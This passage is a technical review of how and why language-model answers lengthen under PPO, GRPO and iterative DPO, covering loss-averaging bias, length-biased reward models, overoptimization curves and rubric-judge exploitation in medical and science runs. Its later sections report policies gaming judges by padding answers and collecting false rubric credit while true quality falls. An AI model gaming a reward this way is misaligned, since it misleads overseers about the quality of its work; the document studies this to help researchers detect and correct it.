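Answers can also get longer when the judge has no preference for length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* describes a PPO run on four olympiad problems that the model never solved. The answers grew longer even though every attempt received a reward of −0.5, regardless of length.

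The paper attributes this to the averaging of PPO's loss over the tokens of an answer. With a common setting (λ = 0.95 in the formula that passes the final reward back to earlier tokens), the reward mainly affects roughly the last 20 tokens. Averaging then divides that effect by the length of the whole answer, T. For a wrong answer the loss is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{0.5}{T \times (1-\lambda)}$$

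That gives 0.01 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for one of 2,000. Since training minimizes the loss, it favors longer wrong answers. For right answers the sign is reversed, so training favors shorter ones.

Standard GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this penalizes wrong answers less per token the longer they are. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer receives −0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token answer receives only −0.001. Among right answers, short ones receive the strongest reinforcement per token.

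Liu and colleagues tested this on competition math, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, length kept increasing after the reward had begun to level off. They then removed GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Length still rose with the reward early on, but it grew much less afterward, and wrong answers on test problems became substantially shorter.

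That comparison removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation makes answers to a number puzzle longer. The researchers then trained one model using only the updates from above-average answers and another using only those from below-average answers. Only the second model's answers lengthened as they had under the full update, so the growth came from penalizing bad answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

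Researchers disagree somewhat about why. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects to Liu and colleagues' explanation because a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, which works against the division. It proposes instead that a negative advantage makes the token that ends the answer less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias from dividing by length is small in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm in which right answers dominate the update and answers tend to shrink.

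Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a group, instead of answer by answer, doesn't remove the effect of length. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that right and wrong answers then carry weight in proportion to their average lengths. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a token-level loss, and its answers grew continuously longer. Raising the limit on answers from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled their average length but added little reward.

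The same averaging code runs whether the reward comes from a math checker or a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by answer length. These included TRL, which Singhal and colleagues had used, and veRL, which was used in the GR³ experiments.

### Telling the two causes apart

The most direct way to test whether the judge or the optimizer makes answers longer is to keep the optimizer and change the judge. If answers still grow when the judge has no preference for length, the optimizer is responsible. Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the judge is responsible, because answers shrank with the balanced reward model on Stack and didn't grow with the harmlessness model. A constant reward would be the cleanest test, but it works only with PPO, since GRPO gets no learning signal from the rewards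 when all those in a group are equal. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that when a model was trained with GRPO on unsolvable problems, only the KL penalty affected it, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

A developer can also keep the judge and change the optimizer, for example by dividing every answer's loss by the same constant instead of by the answer's length. Any growth that disappears was due to dividing by length. A length penalty doesn't help identify the cause, because it can offset growth from either the judge or the optimizer. The GR³ comparison therefore shows that the extra length was unnecessary, but not where it came from.

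Researchers can also track the correlation between score and length within each group during training, which takes less work because the run already produces the data. *Cliff* (2026) shows that in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, the net push on length is upward only if correct answers are longer than incorrect ones. The same reasoning extends to graded scores. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the sum of each answer's advantage times its length is positive only when higher-scoring answers tend to be longer.

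Suppose a group has four answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens with advantages of −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Multiplying each length by its advantage and adding the results gives +400, so the judge's scores push the model toward longer answers. If the scores were in the reverse order, the sum would be −400, and answers that still grew longer would suggest a problem with the optimizer. A positive sum does not prove that the judge is biased, since the longer answers may be better. On a math task with a reliable checker, longer answers that score higher usually are better. With a learned reward model, finding out requires comparing answers of different lengths with a better judge.

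When a checker can label answers right or wrong, comparing the lengths of the two groups offers another clue. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that when GRPO averaged the loss within each answer, one small model's wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, although hard problems also tend to produce long, wrong answers.

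### Removing length bias from the reward model

If the judge causes answers to grow longer, the obvious remedy is to correct the judge. Shen and colleagues jointly trained a reward model of 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one to predict human preferences. They added noise to the small model's input that obscured the meaning of the text but not its length. The small model was meant to learn whatever part of the preferences length could explain, and they discarded it before PPO. With the remaining reward model, answers grew slightly longer and then leveled off. The policy whose answers had grown by 34% with an ordinary reward model showed growth of 14%.

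Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, used a more direct method. While the reward model learns from pairs of answers, a small classifier predicts from its internal representations whether the preferred answer is the longer one. An extra loss term trains the reward model to make this prediction harder. In their data, the preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), but an ordinary reward model trained on the same data still gave higher scores to longer answers, so, as on RLCD, removing an imbalance in the data would not have been enough.

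Their method had a modest effect. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468, and after PPO, answers on Arena-Hard averaged 679 tokens instead of 754. An AI judge preferred the shorter answers 54% of the time. Average accuracy across nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% before training to 66.2% with the debiased reward model, but fell to 61.4% when 0.001 was instead subtracted from the reward for every token. Li, Cheng and colleagues report lengths only for the end of training, so it isn't clear whether their method slowed the growth or stopped it earlier. They also applied the method to DPO, where it shortened answers by 2% to 7%.

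Correcting a judge too strongly can create the opposite bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a learned critic's score as the reward for solving math problems. The critic favored short answers, which was partly justified, and the paper tested a correction meant to remove only the unjustified part. Without the correction, answers became 35% shorter during training. Two intermediate strengths changed length by −4% and +13%, and the full correction made answers 34% longer, until they reached the maximum length allowed in training. Across the four runs, correction strength and change in length had a correlation of 0.98.

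## Response length across rounds of preference optimization

Length can grow especially fast in iterative preference optimization, because each round starts from the longer answers the previous round produced. Published curves include both runaway growth and growth that leveled off, though most have only three or four points, one per round.

### Three rounds of iterative DPO

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained openchat-3.5-0106, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, against a learned reward model called Starling-RM-34B. Each round trained the policy for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on pairs of answers. The first round took its pairs from Nectar, an existing dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. In later rounds, the policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose between them. The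 reference policy was a frozen copy of the policy from the start of each round.

The model's answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark averaged 1,376 characters before training, about 2,060 after one round, and about 5,600 after three rounds, which was nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the longest answers as full of meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning.

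Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs did not significantly increase win rate, so the gains in later rounds must have come from the new answers, the updated reference policy, or both.

### Correcting a win rate for length

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that this rate changes easily with answer length. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

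Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with P as the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to question x:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \;=\; \theta \;+\; \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) \;+\; \psi\,\gamma_x$$

The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The corrected win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predictions with the length term set to zero. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%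 under the instructions to be detailed or concise. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

After three rounds of plain iterative DPO, the openchat model had a raw win rate of 57.6% and a length-controlled one of 45.5%. (The text of the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but its results table has 45.5%. The gap between the two rates is 12 points, which is probably what the text means.)

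Even the corrected figure was well above the 29.6% the model scored after one round, which suggests that it was still improving as its answers grew much longer. But it did worse on two other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, its win rate fell from 22.1% after one round to 18.1% after three. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, its score fell from 6.50 to 6.41, slightly below its score before training. Neither benchmark corrects for length, so the later model's longer answers should, if anything, have helped it.

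One possible explanation is that the length correction is too weak for such long answers. The regression can separate length from quality only if answer lengths vary. If nearly all of a model's answers are far longer than the baseline's, the tanh is close to 1 on nearly every question, so the length term is nearly constant and hard to separate from the model term, θ. Dubois and colleagues also discourage large values of φ, so the regression would tend to attribute the effect of length to θ. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both short and long answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. The metric can also still be manipulated somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

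### A length penalty inside the loss

To stop the growth, Liu, Zhou and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \;+\; \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, had derived the same loss by subtracting α from the reward for every token.

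The new term changes how much the policy learns from each pair. At the start of a round the policy equals the reference, so the first two terms are zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.02, the value that Liu, Zhou and colleagues used, a pair gets a weight of 0.12 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore initially learns about seven times as much from the pair whose preferred answer is shorter.

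The first round had no length penalty, because the top models on AlpacaEval already wrote about 2,000 characters. With the penalty in the next two rounds, answers averaged 1,938 and then 2,045 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% after the first round to 42.1% and then 50.5%, and the MT-Bench score rose to 7.02. Plain iterative DPO reached a win rate 5 points below the final one, with answers almost three times as long. Most of that extra length was therefore unnecessary, as it was in the GR³ experiments.

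Controlling length did not prevent a drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round and then fell to 65.8% by the third.

### A policy that judges its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy as its own judge, so the judge could change during training, unlike the fixed judge in the openchat runs. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of grading. Then, in each DPO round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair.

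| Model | Average length on AlpacaEval | Raw win rate | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one DPO round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two DPO rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Response length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The last column shows how often the model, acting as judge, ranked pairs of answers the same way people did. This agreement rose as the growth in length sped up, so better average accuracy doesn't imply a smaller length bias.

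The win rates in the table are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may account for some of the gain. They also favored the later models more strongly when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some of the improvement may be real, though they too may prefer longer answers.

### Why rounds compound

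Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, express the ideal result of one round as the previous policy, rather than the original model, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β is the KL coefficient. If the judge's scores stay the same, T rounds multiply each probability by exp(Tr/β), the same factor as one round with a KL coefficient of β/T. Four rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.025.

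Each round adds b/β to the log-odds of a yes/no feature, such as a bulleted summary. With b/β = 1, a feature that starts at 5% prevalence reaches about 13%, 28%, 51% and 74% over four rounds. If the original model remained the reference policy, the target would be 13% in every round.

Length behaves similarly. Suppose that answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the judge adds c to the score for each token. Multiplying that distribution by exp(cℓ/β), where ℓ is the length, gives another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by

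$$\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

Longer answers usually vary more in length, so each round tends to add more tokens than the last. If the standard deviation of length, σ, grows in proportion to the mean, doubling the mean quadruples the next increase. If σ stayed constant, each round would add the same number of tokens.

The response lengths that Yuan and colleagues report fit this second version well. Their first DPO round added 460 characters. If the spread were constant, the average after the next round would be 2,012 characters. If it were proportional to length, the average would be about 2,480, close to the measured 2,552. This is only one prediction, and the second round also had more training pairs and a different judge.

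The rule fails in the third round for a Mistral 7B model that Tsai and colleagues trained. The model's answers averaged 1,375 characters before training and 2,424 after one round. A proportional spread then predicts an average of about 5,700 after the second round, close to the measured 5,365, but over 21,000 after the third, compared with a measured 7,506. Compounding can explain the early acceleration, but something else must eventually slow growth. A judge may stop rewarding extra length in answers that are already very long, and one epoch of DPO may not be enough to reach the ideal result.

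The most direct test of restarting from the original model measured personality traits instead of length. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran cycles of DPO in which the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The trait often grew stronger when each cycle continued from the latest model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing there after the second cycle.

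This fits the calculation above, but restarting changed the policy's initial weights as well as the reference policy, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. The experiment also had no judge to rank the answers.

Updating the reference carries forward both useful and harmful changes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which an updated reference gave better results than a fixed one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences have biased the policy, using it as the next reference carries that error into the next round's objective. The penalty then does nothing to correct the error, because it is measured from the biased policy.

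### Length bias outside the training data

Answers can also grow much longer within a single round of DPO, even when the preference data only slightly favor longer answers. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two human-labeled datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization data. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they grew more with a smaller β.

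A policy trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward for any answer:

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Park and colleagues computed this reward for the answers in the training data and found little or no correlation with length. When they computed it for answers the policy had written, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance.

Some of the correlation between length and implicit reward probably comes from the formula itself. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and when the policy has written the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average. (The expected total is β times the KL divergence.) Long answers would therefore tend to score higher even if the policy had no preference for length. The doubling of length is firmer evidence of such a preference because it doesn't depend on the implicit reward.

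Checking the preference data, or the reward's behavior on those data, therefore gives little warning of when length will start to grow. That depends on how the policy behaves once its own answers differ from the examples. In the dialogue run that Park and colleagues followed most closely, answers almost doubled in length within the first 10% of the first epoch of DPO. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length continued to rise.

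In that run, onset and decoupling both occurred within the first tenth of a pass through the data. A developer who measured length only at the end of each round would have missed both. GPT-4 favors long answers, so the quality of the later answers may have fallen more than their win rate suggests. With a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher than without one, and the answers were little more than half as long.

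Training on the policy's own answers can make length growth worse. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a single round of DPO on answers from an existing dataset with a single round on answers the policy had written to the same prompts, using the same model to rank both sets. Responses averaged 1,623 characters after training on the dataset's answers and 2,198 after training on the policy's own. Further rounds made the problem more severe.

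Shen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy's answers to the same prompt are too alike for the judge to rank accurately, and that DPO then strongly reinforces a distinction that may mean little. They show that the preferred and rejected answers are more alike when the policy writes both, but the link from similarity to length is a hypothesis. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the errors would favor long answers, unless the judge relies on length when the answers differ little in other ways.

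A biased implicit reward could carry its bias into later rounds if developers used it as a judge. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tests a method in which the implicit reward from one round ranks the answers for the next. The length-controlled win rate dropped in the third round, but it also dropped when a prompted language model did the ranking, so the implicit reward was not the only possible cause. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

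### Runs in which growth leveled off

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends self-rewarding training by also having the model grade its own grading. Over four rounds, a Llama 3 model's answers stayed close to 2,000 characters, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The researchers attribute the stable length mainly to a change in how they chose training pairs. They treated answers with similar scores as equally good and used length to decide between them.

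Suppose the scores for a prompt range from 3 to 5. With the setting used in the last round, the shortest answer scoring at least 4.2 became the preferred answer, and the longest answer scoring 3.8 or less became the rejected one. A long answer could still be preferred, but only if every shorter one scored below 4.2.

When the researchers turned this rule off for the fourth round, average length rose from 2,064 characters to 2,212 instead of falling to 2,003, as it had with the rule on. The judge therefore still favored longer answers. But the increase was 7%, compared with 64% in Yuan and colleagues' last round, so the rule may not fully explain why length stayed flat. The two experiments also used different base models, and the Llama 3 model's answers were already almost 2,000 characters long at the start.

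In a more puzzling case, Tsai and colleagues applied the same method to a Llama 3.1 model and to Mistral, but response length grew very differently in the two. In each round, GPT-4o rated five of the policy's answers and one that GPT-4o had written, and the policy trained on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. Each round started from the latest policy, which also served as the reference model.

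| Run | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat with length penalty (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | – |
| Llama 3 with length-based selection (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-4o as judge (Tsai and colleagues) | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 | – |
| Llama 3.1, larger Llama as judge (Tsai and colleagues) | 2,237 | 2,763 | 3,025 | 3,185 | – |
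| Mistral, GPT-4o as judge (Tsai and colleagues) | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 | – |

*Average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval.*

With GPT-4o as judge, the first round added slightly more than 1,000 characters to both Llama's and Mistral's answers. The next two rounds added about 500 more for Llama and 5,000 more for Mistral. The answers grew even though the rating instructions reserved the top score for concise ones.

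Tsai and colleagues don't explain why Llama's growth slowed. A shortage of training pairs is an unlikely reason, since the number of new pairs also fell by more than half in the Mistral run, from 63,978 to 27,261. The slowdown also wasn't consistent across Llama runs. One run with GPT-4o as judge ended with answers of 5,324 characters. Another began with supervised fine-tuning, and its answers were 2,092 and 2,285 characters long after the first two rounds, then jumped to 4,342.

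A few very long answers also raised these averages. After the third round of the main Llama run, the median answer was 2,796 characters, about 1,000 below the mean, and about 5% of answers came close to the 4,096-token limit. The mean could therefore rise considerably even if most answers changed little.

Mistral's answers grew 40% longer between the second and third rounds. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 13.6% to 18.4% against GPT-4o but fell from 38.7% to 38.2% against an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4o judged both comparisons and had also rated the training answers, so the gain against GPT-4o may partly reflect Mistral's style becoming more like GPT-4o's.

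Studies published after Tsai and colleagues' 2024 experiments report similar problems. In *MaPPO* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model trained with iterative DPO had a raw win rate of 57.0% and a length-controlled rate of 33.8%, a wider gap than in the openchat run. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge that scores answers along several dimensions. By the third round, iterative methods trained against such a judge produced answers 1.5 to 2 times as long as those from the paper's own method, while their length-controlled win rates stalled.

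The paper's own method kept length nearly flat and reached a higher length-controlled win rate. It rescales each dimension of the judge's score separately, so that a dimension correlated with length can't dominate the total just because its values are larger. It also reduces the weight of any dimension whose share of the variation grows during training. This should work as long as length affects only some of the dimensions, since rescaling wouldn't remove a bias toward longer answers that they all shared.

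## Longer answers and falling quality in rubric-graded medical and science training

In the runs with learned reward models and DPO, length outgrew quality, but few of them included enough quality measurements to show when the change happened. Two 2026 projects with rubric judges measured quality every 20 to 50 steps. In several of their runs, quality peaked partway through training and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Researchers first mapped this pattern in detail in 2022, with learned reward models.

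### The overoptimization curve of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human grading by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained GPT-3 policies against the smaller models with PPO. Because the gold model had supplied the labels, its score defined true quality in this experiment, and any shortfall had to come from the smaller model's failure to copy the gold model exactly.

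The gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, the researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL coefficient). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

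Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Suppose α is 1. With β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, and with β = 0.35, it peaks at 2.2 when d = 6.4. A slightly better judge therefore allows a good deal more training before quality starts to fall.

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to steps and the curve can be read as a timeline. Adding a KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect resembled stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

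Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and they give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then lengthens its answers past the point where that is true, as in the toy model of length above. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Noise in the judge can't easily explain the decline. If a judge's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality would rise less than the score during training, but it would never fall.

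Later work extended the curve without changing its shape much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, and that a length penalty didn't prevent the decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to study how the amount of preference data affects the best achievable gain. The gain grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of labeled comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their law doesn't predict when a training run will peak.

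### Four runs with two judges

A policy can game a rubric, though rubrics might offer some protection because the judge checks stated criteria instead of relying on whatever preferred answers had in common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists padding, which exploits criteria about completeness, as one of three main ways to do this. Developers have widely adopted rubrics, and the survey includes Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose training or data pipelines use rubric-like criteria.

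Mahmoud and colleagues tested the protection directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. The two runs in each domain differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini (weak) and the other used GPT-OSS-120B (strong). All four runs lasted five passes through the data, with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer.

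The researchers chose the judges by comparing their verdicts on each criterion with the majority verdict of the three-model reference panel, using the untrained model's answers. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were lenient. In science it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly denied credit on 4.4%.

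The judges look more alike when measured against human experts' labels. On a score that weights passes and fails equally, the strong judge reached 80 out of 100 in both domains, level with the panel's members. The weak judge reached 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of four to six points on ordinary answers mattered far more once a policy was training against the judges and could exploit their mistakes.

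### The exploitation rate

A rising reward mixes real improvement with credit the judge should have refused. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it accepted them at one checkpoint after rejecting them at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

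Suppose that between steps 200 and 225 the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three panel models reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of the two with weight 1. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%. If even one panel model had accepted the criterion with weight 3, the rate would have been 10%. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

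Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, then stayed near its new level. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In the medical run with the weak judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies wrote better answers throughout but were no less prone to receiving false credit.

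These curves have no clear onset. In the first 25 steps of the science run, nearly two-thirds of the weak judge's new credit was already false. Because the rate is a ratio, its later rise could mean that the policy collected more false credit or that it ran out of genuine improvements to make.

The kinds of mistake hardly changed during training. The researchers had a model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The strong judge made the same mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. The growth seems to have come steadily from many small errors, with no sign that the policy found one trick and then used it more widely.

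### Quality and length, checkpoint by checkpoint

For the two medical runs, Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the policy every 50 steps on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Physicians wrote the benchmark's rubrics, and neither of the judges used in training did the grading.

| Step | Score under the weak judge | Score under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
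| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Until step 200, training with the weak judge improved the model nearly as much as training with the strong one. The weak-judge run then lost about a fifth of its gain (the researchers report 25%, but the scores in their table give 19%). The drop is small, though all five later checkpoints scored below the peak. On other prompts, the reference panel's reward for the weak-judge policy peaked at a similar point, rising from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and ending at 0.360. Each setting had only one run, so the peak might have come at a different step with another random seed.

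The fall was smaller than the 2022 formula would predict if d had grown in proportion to steps. Under that assumption, the policy would have lost 57% of its peak gain by step 450, which is 2.25 times as far into the run as step 200. The KL penalty probably slowed the policy's movement late in the run, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly trained without one.

A finer series gives both the HealthBench score and the average length of the answers. Its scores match those of the strong-judge run.

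| Checkpoint | HealthBench score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.212 | 2,067 |
| 75 | 0.252 | 2,692 |
| 175 | 0.278 | 3,037 |
| 275 | 0.300 | 3,254 |
| 375 | 0.314 | 3,400 |
| 425 | 0.313 | 3,470 |
| Last | 0.308 | 3,444 |

Answer length grew by about 8 characters per step over the first 75 steps and by less than 2 per step between checkpoints 225 and 375. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the score as leveling off around checkpoint 375 while length continues to grow, but the last two average lengths they report are only 1% to 2% above the one at 375. Score and length rose and leveled off together, with no visible decoupling in this series.

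HealthBench may be poor at detecting a fall in quality, because it also rewards longer answers. Developers who report results on it have begun to correct for this. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character over 2,000 and adds the same amount for every character under. On HealthBench Professional, one version of the benchmark, the correction puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had led by more than five points.

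The same correction gives a rough estimate of how much of the strong-judge run's gain came with longer answers. The report uses a rate of 0.0000294 per character for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for the harder HealthBench Hard. By checkpoint 375, the policy had gained 0.102 on the uncorrected score. The lower rate would leave 0.063 of that gain, and the higher rate would leave none. Neither rate was meant for the set of conversations used here, so the true corrected gain could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

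On test prompts like those in training, answers grew much more, from 2,086 characters to 5,778, a factor of 2.8. The researchers give the same figure for the strong judge in medicine. Under the weak judge, medical answers grew 4.1-fold. From the same starting length, that would be about 8,600 characters, which is roughly what the 2,000-token limit allows, so the limit may be the only reason they didn't grow longer. Science answers grew 1.6-fold under the strong judge and 2.4-fold under the weak one.

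### What the rubrics left out

The strong judge seldom gave credit that the panel would refuse, and the HealthBench score did not fall, but the policy trained against that judge still got worse by another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three panel models pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the final checkpoint. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

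The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
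| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness improved, but conciseness fell sharply. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by about 2.3 points under the weak medical judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one. In each domain, the loss was larger under the judge that produced longer answers. The losses were much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where answers had grown by only two-thirds.

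The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria about what an answer should include, such as a stated fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what it should avoid, such as false statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, the share of the weight that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria about inclusion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria about avoidance. Nearly all of the improvement in rubric score therefore came from adding content, with the largest rise on safety disclaimers.

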